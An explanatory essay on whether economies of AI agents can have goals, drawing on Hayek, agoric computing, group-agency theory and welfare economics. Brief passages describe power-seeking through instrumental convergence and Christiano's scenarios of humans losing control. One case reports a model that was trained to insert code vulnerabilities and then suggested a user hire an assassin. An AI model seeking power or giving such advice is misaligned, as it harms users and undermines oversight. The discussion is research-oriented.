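# Comparing AI systems to markets and economies: can a distributed economic system have goals of its own?

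## What does it mean to compare AI with an economy?

Some researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence to look less like a mind than like an economy, made up of many specialised systems that trade, compete and divide labour. Studies of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, have by contrast typically pictured one rational decision-maker with a goal, as the engineer Eric Drexler observed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Much of the worry about AI comes from that picture, since a very capable machine with the wrong goal would be very effective at pursuing it. An economy has no obvious part that would hold such a goal, so it is unclear how much of the worry applies to AI that resembles one.

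One way to automate a large city's food supply is to build a single AI with a model of the whole city, the objective of keeping every shop stocked at the lowest cost, and the authority to give orders. It compares possible plans, picks the one that scores best and sends out the lorries. Another way is to let ten thousand AI systems with different owners trade with one another. One sells forecasts of tomorrow's demand for milk, another rents out refrigerated lorries by the hour, several hundred bid against each other for wheat, and none has the task of feeding the city. The market may feed the city just as well. But a mayor who wants less waste can rewrite the single AI's objective, whereas the market as a whole has no written objective, so she would have to change the rules, the taxes or what thousands of owners ask their systems to do.

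### Agents and the people they work for

In AI research, an agent is a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on something it aims at. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes a similar idea, "agentic planning", as making and executing plans in pursuit of objectives. Economists use the word differently. For the economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, an agent is someone you pay to assist you, and you are the principal. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting good service from someone who knows more than you do, or whom you cannot watch all the time. An AI that rents lorries can be an agent in both senses, because it makes plans and does so on somebody's behalf.

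Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, connect the two meanings. A contract between employer and employee cannot cover every circumstance, and neither can the reward a developer uses to train an AI. So although AI agents optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". In one of their examples, researchers further trained a language model to slip security holes into computer code. The model then suggested that a user with marital troubles try hiring an assassin, which it had not done before this training.

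An AI system has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its user or owner wants. An intent-aligned system may still fail, and its owner may want something that is bad for everyone else. For example, a wheat-buying AI that tries to corner the market because its owner told it to is intent-aligned.

Researchers worry about agents with the wrong aims partly because so many aims call for the same means. Systems that want to deliver wheat, win at chess or cure a disease can all use more money and computing power, and none can achieve its aim if someone switches it off first. This overlap is called *instrumental convergence*, and it explains how an agent might seek power without valuing power for itself. Drexler accepts that a wide range of goals leads to these common subgoals but denies that all goals do. A system whose whole task is to translate one page by noon, on a fixed allowance of computing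 time, would gain little from seeking power.

### What prices do, and what they leave out

The economic half of the comparison owes most to Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central planning. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy runs on never exists in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half-empty, and an estate agent knows of openings that will be gone next week. Very little of this can go into the statistics a planning board would use, so somebody on the spot must make the decision. The remaining problem is how that person learns enough about everyone else.

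Hayek's answer was the price. Suppose a source of tin dries up, or somebody finds a valuable new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and more expensive, and the people who use it economise without needing to know which of the two happened. Some switch to substitutes, which makes those scarcer in turn, and the adjustment spreads to the substitutes' own substitutes and to everything made from any of them. Tens of thousands of people end up responding to an event that perhaps a handful of them have heard of. Hayek remarked that a single mind with all the information might conceivably have arrived at the same solution. People are tempted to talk about markets as if they were minds because the outcome resembles what a planner would have aimed for, even though nobody aimed for it.

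A single mind can also resemble an economy. Hayek argued that even a single controlling mind could not rethink its whole plan for each small change. It would have to assign a number to every scarce resource and reason with those numbers, much like internal prices.

Prices need competition to work well. Under competition, sellers can take each other's customers, and buyers each other's supplies, so a seller whose costs stay above the going price loses money and eventually leaves the market. Economists idealise this as *competitive equilibrium*, a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market, with each participant too small to move prices and so taking them as given.

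For a single market the arithmetic is easy. Say that AI systems rent processor time from one another, and that at a price of p per hour the buyers want 100 − 2p hours while the sellers offer 3p. The two match when 100 − 2p = 3p, which gives a price of 20 and 60 hours of rented time. At a price of 25, buyers want only 50 hours and sellers offer 75, so the owners of idle machines have a reason to charge less. At a price of 10, buyers want 80 hours and can get only 30, so some of them will offer more. The price tends towards 20, though no participant has 20 as its target. (The definition itself covers only the resting point. How prices get there, or whether they do, is a separate matter, and Hayek thought equilibrium analysis "no more than a useful preliminary" to the real problem.)

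Under certain conditions a competitive equilibrium is also efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. One condition is that there are no *externalities*, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and are not included in its price. Families along the lorry route breathe the fumes, and neither the bakery nor the haulier pays them for it. Haulage is therefore too cheap and too many lorries run, even if every lorry does exactly what its owner asked.

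AI systems that shop on people's behalf could also distort prices. Hadfield and Koh consider systems that sometimes misjudge what their users want. If each buyer is small, and the errors are independent and average out to zero, prices still reflect what people want. But if many systems favour the same marketplace, or a third party has learned to manipulate them, the errors add up and prices become misleading. The errors seem unlikely to be independent where a few developers supply most of the systems.

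### From Hayek to software that trades

In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) suggested organising computation as a market. They called this an "agoric" system, after the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place. In their sketch, the owners of processor time and storage charge programs for using them. Programs pass these costs on to the programs they serve, perhaps adding a royalty, and the final user pays the total. Each program can follow the simple rule of selling its output for more than its inputs cost. Because prices summarise what the rest of the system would have to give up, a program that follows this rule adds value for others without any information about them.

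Miller and Drexler expected a mix of trade and central direction. Negotiating and keeping accounts have costs, and they drew on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that firms exist to save those costs. So they expected small programs to cluster into "firms" that run on instructions, with the whole system consisting of "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". Any real system is therefore likely to fall somewhere between one planner and ten thousand traders.

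They also argued that a market can be highly intelligent, if intelligence means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals efficiently, and that no individual could equal what the computer industry has accomplished. But a market's members have diverse goals, they wrote, and "the system as a whole will typically have no goals". They supported this last claim only by citing Hayek, so it is better read as a starting assumption than as a result.

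Miller and Drexler were optimistic about externalities. A legal system can only punish theft, but a computer can make it impossible for one program to tamper with another, so activity inside the machine need not affect programs that haven't consented to the effects. But they also imagined trading programs that lease space for new hardware and hire people, and nothing in the design protects people outside the machine from the side effects.

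Hanson brought the economic view into the argument about AI risk. In late 2008, he and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then shared a blog, debated whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake everyone else. Their posts became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), named after their word for this sudden leap, "foom". Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding. He and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its risks were already worth studying. They disagreed about how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning.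 Hanson put the probability below 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

Developers have since made it a commercial aim to build software that trades. Hadfield and Koh cite a proposed test in which an AI is given $100,000 and told to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. They also describe OpenAI's five-stage scale, where stage three is agents that act for a user over several days and stage five is AI systems that function as entire organisations.

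### Three questions that often run together

The claim that advanced AI will take the form of an economy is a forecast, and it could prove right or wrong. Hadfield and Koh point out that the obstacles to unlimited growth in human firms, such as slow communication and a dislike of work, seem to be specific to humans. Firms staffed by AI might therefore absorb much of the market around them, and an economy of AI systems could shrink to a few very large planners.

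Drexler thinks superintelligence could arrive as a wide range of AI services, including services that develop new ones, rather than as a single agent.

Hanson thinks it very unlikely that one AI system would suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world, because innovation has mostly come in small steps spread across many industries and places.

Whether such a system can have goals of its own depends on what counts as having a goal, so a forecast can't settle the question. The processor market that drifts back to a price of 20 behaves a little like something with a target, and people will disagree about whether that is enough to count as having a goal. It also matters whose goals they are, since a system might move in a definite direction only because some of its members have come to dominate the others.

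In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways people could lose control without any single machine seizing it. Society could get better and better at pursuing whatever it can measure, and training could give rise to "greedy" patterns that expand their own influence.

An economy of AI systems could do great harm without having any goals, since ordinary economies already do harm that nobody intends. Drivers cause traffic jams, for example, though no driver wants one and the traffic has no goal of its own. So showing that an AI economy has no goals would not show that it is safe, and a disaster would not prove that the system had aimed for it. It is still unclear how large such harm could become, and whether people could still correct it once AI systems did most of the work.

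Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, believes things could go badly wrong even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. He thinks this could happen through processes that tend to play out in much the same way whichever agents carry out the steps.

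## What does it take for a system to have a goal?

A market for processor time whose price drifts back to 20 has a goal in some senses of the word but not in others. Four senses matter for an economy of AI systems. A *tendency* is a direction in which a system moves, with nothing to restore that movement after a disturbance. A *self-correcting tendency* is one that feedback restores after a disturbance. An *as-if goal* is a quantity that we can assume a system maximises in order to predict what it does, whether or not anything in the system represents that quantity. A *represented goal* is an end that the system represents and uses to choose among actions.

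The differences matter most when somebody tries to stop the system. A single intervention can end a simple tendency. A self-correcting tendency resumes, but often in the same way as before, so people can learn how it recovers and prevent it. A system that represents its goal may look for a way to reach it that nobody else has thought of. Two people can agree on all the facts about an economy and still disagree about whether it "wants" to grow, because they mean different things by "wants".

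### Pushing a system off course

The easiest way to test whether a system has a goal is to disturb it and see whether it still heads for the same outcome. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that moves towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states (the "basin of attraction"), and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way. A growing tree and a team of builders fit this definition, but a satellite and a table of rolling billiard balls do not. A nudge leaves the satellite in a slightly different orbit, and if someone moves one ball while the others are rolling, the balls are likely to come to rest in quite different places.

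Flint's main example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It holds an estimate x, measures the error as (x² − 2)², and repeatedly moves x a little way down the slope of that error, which is 4x(x² − 2). At x = 1 the slope is −4, so with a step size of 0.001 the next estimate is 1.004, and later ones creep up towards 1.414. Now suppose somebody reaches into the running program and overwrites the estimate with 3. The slope there is 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the program works its way back down to the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after such treatment. (Flint has the program recovering from any number at all, which is too generous. An estimate of −3 ends up at −1.414, and from 100 each step overshoots further than the last. But Flint does say that every basin has an edge.)

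Builders on a sealed site also pass this test. If someone takes down a few walls overnight, the builders put up new ones in the morning. A bottle cap keeps water in a small space, but it fails the test because a water molecule that gets outside has no tendency to go back in.

Flint also counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball, whereas a capable robot tasked with getting the ball down would lift it over. Flint treats this as a difference of degree, with the robot making the system robust to more kinds of disturbance.

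For AI economies, it helps to be stricter than Flint's definition and look at how a system is restored after a disturbance. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with its setting and switches the heater on or off to close the gap. This process of correcting a detected error is called feedback. Gravity pulls a ball back to the bottom of a valley without any such comparison, so the ball meets Flint's definition but doesn't have a self-correcting tendency, although the boundary between the two is blurry.

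Another distinction in the essay that bears on economies is whether an observer can separate the part of a system that optimises from the part it works on. This is easy with a robot moving a vase. But a tree cut off at the base can grow a new trunk, and no particular part of it controls the growth.

The other is how easily someone could give the system a new target. A few changes to a robot's memory will make it take the vase somewhere else, but making a tree grow leaves of a different shape would require changing the genetic code in all its cells at once. Similarly, the mayor can redirect a single planner by rewriting its objective, but would have to change the rules for ten thousand traders to redirect a market.

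### Predicting a system by what it seems to want

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that doesn't depend on how a system works inside. An observer treats the system as if it had beliefs and desires, works out what it would sensibly do, and checks whether it does that. Dennett called this taking the "intentional stance", and he defined an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" this way. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher List (2021) quotes this definition and compares it with Turing's test for machine intelligence. People and complex animals pass Dennett's test, but a volcano doesn't, because physics predicts its behavior better.

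If having a goal only means maximising some function, then every system has one. For any record of behaviour, we can define a function that equals 1 if the system does exactly what the record contains and 0 if it does anything else. The system has maximised that function. In the same way, a stone maximises lying still, and an economy in a slump maximises unemployment. We would therefore learn nothing about an AI economy by discovering that it has a goal in this sense.

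The reply is that a goal has to describe a system's behaviour more briefly than a full record would, and also predict what the system will do next. Suppose someone logs whether a heater is on or off every minute for a day, making 1,440 entries. Given the temperature readings, the goal "keep the room at 20 degrees" is enough to reconstruct nearly all of the entries and to predict the next one. The made-up function contains the whole log, so it is just as long, and it doesn't help predict the next entry.

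Describing a system by its goal should also work better than describing it in other ways. For a thermostat, the rule "on below 20 degrees, off otherwise" is about as short as the goal "keep the room at 20", so mentioning a goal adds little. For a large firm, nobody could write down the full mechanism, which would include the habits of thousands of employees. The description "it tries to raise its profit" is crude, but it is short and predicts a good deal about what the firm will do.

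Orseau and colleagues used compression to define an agent formally in 2018. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, find two problems with this definition. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already too short for any objective to compress. The definition also considers only what a system actually does, so it may wrongly count a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe and stops the water effectively.

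### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues propose a causal test, under which an agent is roughly a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm, for example, will probably change its price if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent under this test, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

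Their worked example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, with probability 0.30. Seeing it head right doesn't show much, since it might do that wherever the cheese is. So the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the left to 0.9 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to heading left, which now finds the cheese with probability 0.70, then the cheese was a reason for its behaviour. The experimenter can also test this by changing the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, which makes heading left the better way to reach cheese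 on the right.

The mouse has to be able to learn about the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese once, without warning, even a very clever mouse will go the wrong way.

A thermostat fails this test. If an engineer rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reward, because the training process adapts but the finished system generally doesn't once its settings are frozen. That seems less true of AI systems that can read a description of the changed situation and revise their plans without retraining.

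Adaptation is weaker evidence of a goal than it seems, because a system can respond when its actions start having different effects through many small local reactions, without a record of the goal anywhere. When food moves, for example, an ant colony shifts its trails, though no ant surveys the nest's supplies and decides what to do.

For List, an intentional agent has internal states that represent how things are, internal states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. For Dennett, to be an agent is just to be successfully interpretable as one. List treats successful interpretation as good evidence that the internal states exist, though it could be misleading. This disagreement corresponds to the distinction between as-if goals and represented goals.

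An observer who suspects that a system has a represented goal can therefore test for it in two ways. The first is to run the causal test without the designers' involvement and see whether the system finds new actions that serve the same goal. The second is to find whatever encodes the goal, change it, and see whether the behaviour changes to match. In a company, that might mean replacing a board resolution and checking what the staff do the next month.

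### How a group can hold a view that its members reject

A company consists of people who already have beliefs and aims, but its view on a question cannot always be what most of them think. List and Pettit (2002) show this in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, starting from a case that legal scholars had noticed. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

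| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons consistently. But if the court takes the majority view on all three questions, it holds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable, which contradicts the law it has to apply. If it votes only on liability, it finds him not liable. If it votes on the two premises and infers the conclusion, it finds him liable, although two of its three judges think he isn't. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*.

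With more premises, a group can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In another of their examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each premise, so the group will make the sacrifice if it votes on the premises and reasons from the results.

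List and Pettit prove that the same problem affects any procedure that resembles majority voting in certain respects. The important one here is that the votes on each question settle that question. A group that follows its members' opinions on every question risks contradicting itself, so to stay consistent it may sometimes have to overrule a majority.

A group that pursues a purpose over time will find this choice hard to avoid. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and its earlier votes affect which answers are consistent. If it ignores them, it may make commitments that it cannot carry out together, and it will struggle to justify itself to its members or to outsiders. To avoid this, the party needs a procedure that keeps its judgments consistent, which List and Pettit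 call ensuring "collective rationality". It might reason from premises, as the court could, or keep the popular conclusion and give up a premise.

A group with such a procedure can have attitudes that polling its members one question at a time could not reveal. This is partly why List regards some organised groups as agents. He also notes that economists model firms as rational actors, and that their theory would explain less if they didn't. He excludes pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, and even workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents. An organisation can still be an agent when its members disagree.

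Philosophers still dispute the larger claim. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, argues that the step from voting paradoxes to irreducible group agents relies on an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine a group's intention. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts the theory of group agents with an evolutionary account of how individuals align their intentions. This dispute matters less than it may seem for comparing companies with markets, because a company has a way of settling what its goals are, even if those goals are nothing more than facts about its members.

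### Five systems compared

In the table below, each column is harder to satisfy than the one before.

| System | Moves in a steady direction? | Recovers through feedback? | Does a short objective predict it? | Represents an end and chooses by it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | yes, downhill | no, gravity does the work | no better than physics does | no |
| Thermostat | yes | yes | barely | no |
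| Ant colony | yes | yes | often | probably not |
| Company | yes | yes | often | yes, if its procedures work |
| Market | often | often | sometimes | no |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Whether a river recovers from a landslide, for example, depends on which target the observer has in mind. The blocked water rises until it spills over the lowest point and continues downhill, which looks like recovery. But if the new route leads into a different valley, nothing brings the river back to its old mouth.

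Even if the thermostat's setting counts as a represented end, the thermostat fails the last test because it doesn't use the setting to choose among actions by their effects, as the rewired heater shows. The colony is harder to judge. Its trails record where food is, so it has something like the first of List's inner states, but it's hard to identify anything in the nest that encodes a goal.

A market can have an as-if goal in a fairly exact sense. In the processor market from earlier, demand is 100 − 2p and supply is 3p, so the last of q hours is worth 50 − q/2 to a buyer and costs a seller q/3. Adding up value minus cost over all the hours gives 50q − 5q²/12, which is largest at q = 60, the number of hours the market trades. If a third of the machines fail, sellers offer only 2p. Value minus cost is then largest at 50 hours, and the market moves to 50 hours at a price of 25. An observer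 who assumed that the market was trying to maximise value minus cost would have predicted the hours traded correctly both times, though no trader was trying to maximise it.

Ordinary supply and demand analysis would have predicted the same numbers, so attributing a goal adds nothing here, just as with the thermostat. The question is harder for a whole economy, and economists have studied whether the combined demand of many buyers can be treated as the demand of a single buyer.

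Unlike a company, a market has no procedure for making collective decisions. A company has a board that votes, minutes that record its decisions, and managers whose job is to act on those decisions and notice when two of them conflict. If someone objects that a new plan contradicts last year's strategy, the company has a way of dealing with the objection. In the wheat market, each member decides what to buy and sell, and the price results from those decisions. The market has no policy of its own, so nobody has to reconcile the price with one.

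Trading keeps a market's prices consistent. If wheat costs more in one town than in the next by more than the cost of transport, traders buy in the cheap town and sell in the expensive one until the gap closes. This resembles the consistency that List and Pettit want from a group, and it needs no committee. But the traders close the gap for their own profit, and doing so does not give the market a goal that guides its choice of actions. Writers on AI economies have also tended to avoid the language of goals and agents. Drexler speaks of "tropisms" in systems of services, and Critch declines to call the processes he describes agents.

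Whether a large group of AI systems would be more like the company or the market depends on how people organise it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists large collectives of AI agents among four possible routes to superintelligence, which it informally describes as being more capable than large organisations of humans. That description covers only capability, so a collective could meet it without having any goal of its own. If its members merely trade, it belongs in the last row of the table. If their owners give them a common budget, a shared record of past decisions and a rule for resolving conflicts between those decisions, it has most of what makes a company an agent.

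## Does a market have preferences of its own?

Miller and Drexler took the idea that a market has no goals from Hayek, who defends it at length in the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. Hayek argues that an economy, in the strict sense, is something such as a household, farm or business, which divides its means among competing ends according to one plan and one ranking. A country's market connects many such economies but isn't one itself. "The market order serves no such single order of ends," he writes. He thought the word "economy" was misleading for a market, so he called it a "catallaxy", from a Greek verb that meant both "to exchange" and "to change from enemy into friend".

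In Hayek's account, people who exchange things don't have to agree about ends. A firm that rents out processor time needn't know whether a customer is using it to design a vaccine or plan a fraud, and Hayek accepts that people in a market sometimes help achieve things they would condemn if they knew about them. Traders don't have to be selfish either. Two charities with different causes can gain from trade, and they are likely to gain more the more their needs differ. The drawback is that nothing ensures that important needs are met before trivial ones. Hayek thought nothing could, because a market has no single ranking that makes one need more important than another.

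This argument is convincing about represented goals, because a market, unlike a household that runs short of money, has no ranking of its own to consult. But a system can have an as-if goal without representing anything, and economists have proved that competitive markets maximise something.

### What a competitive market maximises

According to the *first welfare theorem*, a competitive equilibrium is efficient. To prove it, suppose some other division of the same goods made A better off and nobody worse off. At the going prices, A's new basket must cost more than she has, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as they have, or they could have afforded something slightly better than what they chose. So the new baskets together cost more than everyone's combined wealth. But they contain the same goods at the same prices, so this is impossible.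 Besides price-taking and the absence of externalities, the proof assumes that everyone always wants a little more of something.

Efficiency alone is too weak a condition to be a goal. Giving everything to one person is efficient, because any change would leave her with less, and so is giving everything to someone else. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi proved that a competitive equilibrium also maximises a particular weighted sum of the participants' utilities. Each person's weight is the inverse of her marginal utility of income, the utility she would get from one more pound. An extra pound usually matters less to rich people, so they usually have larger weights. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Negishi's paper calls this sum "the market's social welfare function", which gives most weight to the desires of those who need goods least.

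Suppose a market has two traders, A and B, and one unit each of two goods, x and y. A always spends 80% of her wealth on x and 20% on y, and B does the reverse. If they each own half of both goods, together they spend 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of their wealth on x, and the two goods have the same price. If A owns 90% of both goods and B owns the rest, together they spend 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% on x and 26% on y. There is still one unit of each good, so the price of x in terms of y is 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85.

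| A's share of wealth | Market's spending on x | Price of x in units of y | A ends up with | B ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.80 x, 0.20 y | 0.20 x, 0.80 y |
| 90% | 74% | 2.85 | 0.97 x, 0.69 y | 0.03 x, 0.31 y |

Negishi's theorem gives the same division. The standard utility function for someone with A's habits is 0.8 ln x + 0.2 ln y. Her marginal utility of income is then 1 divided by her wealth, so her weight is her wealth. A planner maximising 0.9 times A's utility plus 0.1 times B's would divide x so that a little more of it would add the same amount to the total whoever received it. That happens when 0.72 divided by A's amount equals 0.02 divided by B's. A therefore gets 36 times as much x as B, or 0.97 of the unit.

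The 74% figure is an average of the shares that two people want to spend on x, weighted by what they own. Neither of them wants to spend 74% of their own money on x. The average changes when ownership changes, even if their tastes and the rules of the market stay the same. If machines came to own most of an economy, its as-if goal would likewise shift toward the way they spend.

While A's share stays at 90%, the as-if goal also gives correct predictions. The market behaves like one shopper who always spends 74% of her money on x, so if half of the x disappears, its price doubles to about 5.7. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) describe a broader class of such markets, in which people have homogeneous utility functions. Roughly, this means they buy the same mix of goods whether they are rich or poor. In these markets, a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted geometric mean of utilities, which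 is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of their logarithms.

Outside this class, Negishi's weights are much less useful for prediction. To work out somebody's marginal utility of income, an observer generally has to know the equilibrium prices, and those are what she was trying to predict. The weights also depend on the scale she uses for each person's utility. If she multiplies A's utility function by ten, A's weight falls to a tenth of what it was, even though nothing in the market has changed. So the weights are a poor guide to how much a market "cares" about anyone.

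Hayek made the related objection that judging a market by how well it satisfies demand is circular, because the strength of each demand depends on incomes, which themselves depend on the market. In the two-trader market, the outcome where A owns 90% scores best by the weights that this ownership produces, and the equal outcome scores best by equal weights, so neither set of weights can show which pattern of ownership is better.

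### When a market stops resembling one buyer

So far A has owned the same share of both goods, which means a change in prices can't make her richer or poorer relative to B. But most people own some goods and not others. Suppose A owns all of the x and B owns all of the y, and each uses the goods in fixed proportions. A wants two units of x for every unit of y, and B wants two units of y for every unit of x.

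At equal prices, A buys 0.67 units of x and 0.33 of y, B buys 0.33 of x and 0.67 of y, and the market clears. If the price of x doubles, A's holding of x is worth twice as much, so she can afford 0.8 of x and 0.4 of y, while B can afford only 0.25 of x and 0.5 of y. Their combined demand for x therefore rises with its price, from 1 unit to 1.05, while their demand for y falls from 1 unit to 0.9.

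A single shopper with settled tastes would not do this. At equal prices, the buyers together chose one unit of each good when they could have afforded 1.05 of x and 0.9 of y. At the higher price, they chose 1.05 of x and 0.9 of y when they could still have afforded one of each. This breaks a rule economists call the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. This market also doesn't tend to return to its equilibrium. At the higher price, buyers want more x than exists, which pushes the price up further, whereas the processor market drifted back to 20.

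In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that such behaviour is not a special case. Kirman (1992) explains their result in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*. Total demand inherits three properties from ordinary consumers. It doesn't jump when prices change slightly, the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they own, and doubling every price makes no difference. It need not have any others. For any pattern of demand with these three properties, it is possible to construct a set of ordinary consumers who produce it, at least as long as no price gets too close to zero.

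Kirman and Koch proved in 1986 that even consumers with identical preferences and nearly identical incomes can produce any such pattern of demand. This matters for AI because many of the traders in an AI economy could be copies of one model. Even if the copies all had the same preferences, together they might not behave like one large buyer with those preferences.

W. M. Gorman worked out in 1953 when total demand doesn't depend on who has the money. Everyone has to spend an extra pound in the same way, though they may differ in what they buy before that. A and B fail this condition because A spends 80% on x and B spends 20%, so moving a pound from B to A raises spending on x by 60 pence. The processor market satisfies it if the buyers' demand of 100 − 2p doesn't depend on how rich they are. In that case, the market's as-if goal stays the same when wealth changes hands. Jackson and Yariv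 (2018) point out in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that Gorman's condition is very restrictive.

Jackson and Yariv find that, for many types of preferences that economists use, a group's preferences are of the same type as its members' only if the members are all alike. For example, two AI systems might manage a fund together, with equal weight on each one's utility. Each has a constant degree of risk aversion, 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other, where 0 means caring only about the average payoff. By Jackson and Yariv's formula, the pair's risk aversion is 0.5 when the payoff is 1 unit but only about 0.24 when it is 100. The pair becomes less risk-averse as the payoff grows, a disposition that neither member has.

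Variety among buyers can make a market more orderly. Kirman describes an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which tastes are so spread out that total demand is well behaved and equilibrium is unique and stable. The buyers don't have to maximise anything, as long as they stay within their budgets. If tastes vary enough, the whole economy behaves like a single rational consumer from a textbook, even if none of the buyers does. Kirman says this consumer doesn't represent the people in the economy in any meaningful way.

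Many macroeconomists nevertheless model all the consumers in an economy as one "representative agent". Kirman thinks this agent "deserves a decent burial", partly because it gives bad predictions when a policy affects people differently. If a tax reduces A's share of wealth from 90% to 70% and the difference goes to B, a representative agent based on the old data would still spend 74% on x, but A and B together would spend 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%.

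He also describes an example by Michael Jerison in which the representative agent makes exactly the choices that the group makes in total, but prefers the first of two situations even though every member prefers the second. This can happen because the representative agent's preferences concern only the group's totals, while each member cares about what she gets. (It can't happen with A and B while they keep their 80/20 habits and fixed shares of wealth, since their representative's utility is a weighted sum of theirs.) An observer could therefore identify an economy's as-if goal correctly and still be wrong about whether achieving it would be good for anyone.

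### Consistent prices without consistent ends

Several results in decision theory, which AI researchers often call coherence theorems, suggest that a system must either maximise some utility function or waste resources. In the usual illustration, a "money pump", someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x pays a little for each swap and ends up with the item she started with and less money. Markets are very hard to exploit this way because arbitrage, the kind of trading that evens out wheat prices between towns, soon removes the profit. One might conclude that a market has a utility function.

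The AI researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that it doesn't. A market's choices depend on who owns what, and prices don't reveal this. Suppose that x and y have the same price and A, with her 80/20 habits, owns nearly everything, namely 80 units of x and 20 of y. An outsider offers 35 units of y for 16 of x, all or nothing. A accepts, because she has plenty of x. Now suppose that B owns nearly everything, with 20 units of x and 80 of y. The price is still 1, but B refuses the same offer, which would leave him with only 4 units of x. Nate Soares, another AI researcher, gives a similar example in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). (His figures depend on a mistake in a derivative, but the point survives.)

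Arbitrage therefore makes prices consistent with one another, but it doesn't make the market's goals consistent over time. In the two-trader market, neither a price of 1 nor a price of 2.85 creates an arbitrage opportunity. Nobody can make a riskless profit just because the market spent 50% on x last year and spends 74% this year.

Wentworth instead treated a market as an agent with *incomplete preferences*, like a committee whose members all have a veto. The committee makes a change only if it leaves no member worse off. If some members would gain from a change and others would lose, the committee keeps what it has, whichever of the two options that is. An indifferent agent, by contrast, would be willing to swap either way. A market therefore never chooses between two distributions of wealth, because the traders who would lose from a redistribution won't agree to it.

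Soares objected that clever traders would combine offers that one of them would veto separately. Suppose an outsider makes two offers. Under the first, A loses one unit of x and B gains two units of y. Under the second, A gains three units of x and B loses two units of y. A would veto the first offer and B would veto the second. But if they accept both, B breaks even and A gains two units of x, one of which she can give to B. Soares expects capable agents to find deals like this, and so to behave together like a single agent with preferences about who gets what.

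Wentworth came to agree, and retracted his claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). His new argument works even if the members can't pay each other. In his example, John and David share a pizza and change the topping only if both approve. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John blocks any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they sometimes get stuck with mushroom although both would rather have pepperoni. They can agree beforehand to give up each veto with a set probability, chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before. They then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. Wentworth argues that members of a group have a reason to keep making such contracts until the group maximises a single utility function.

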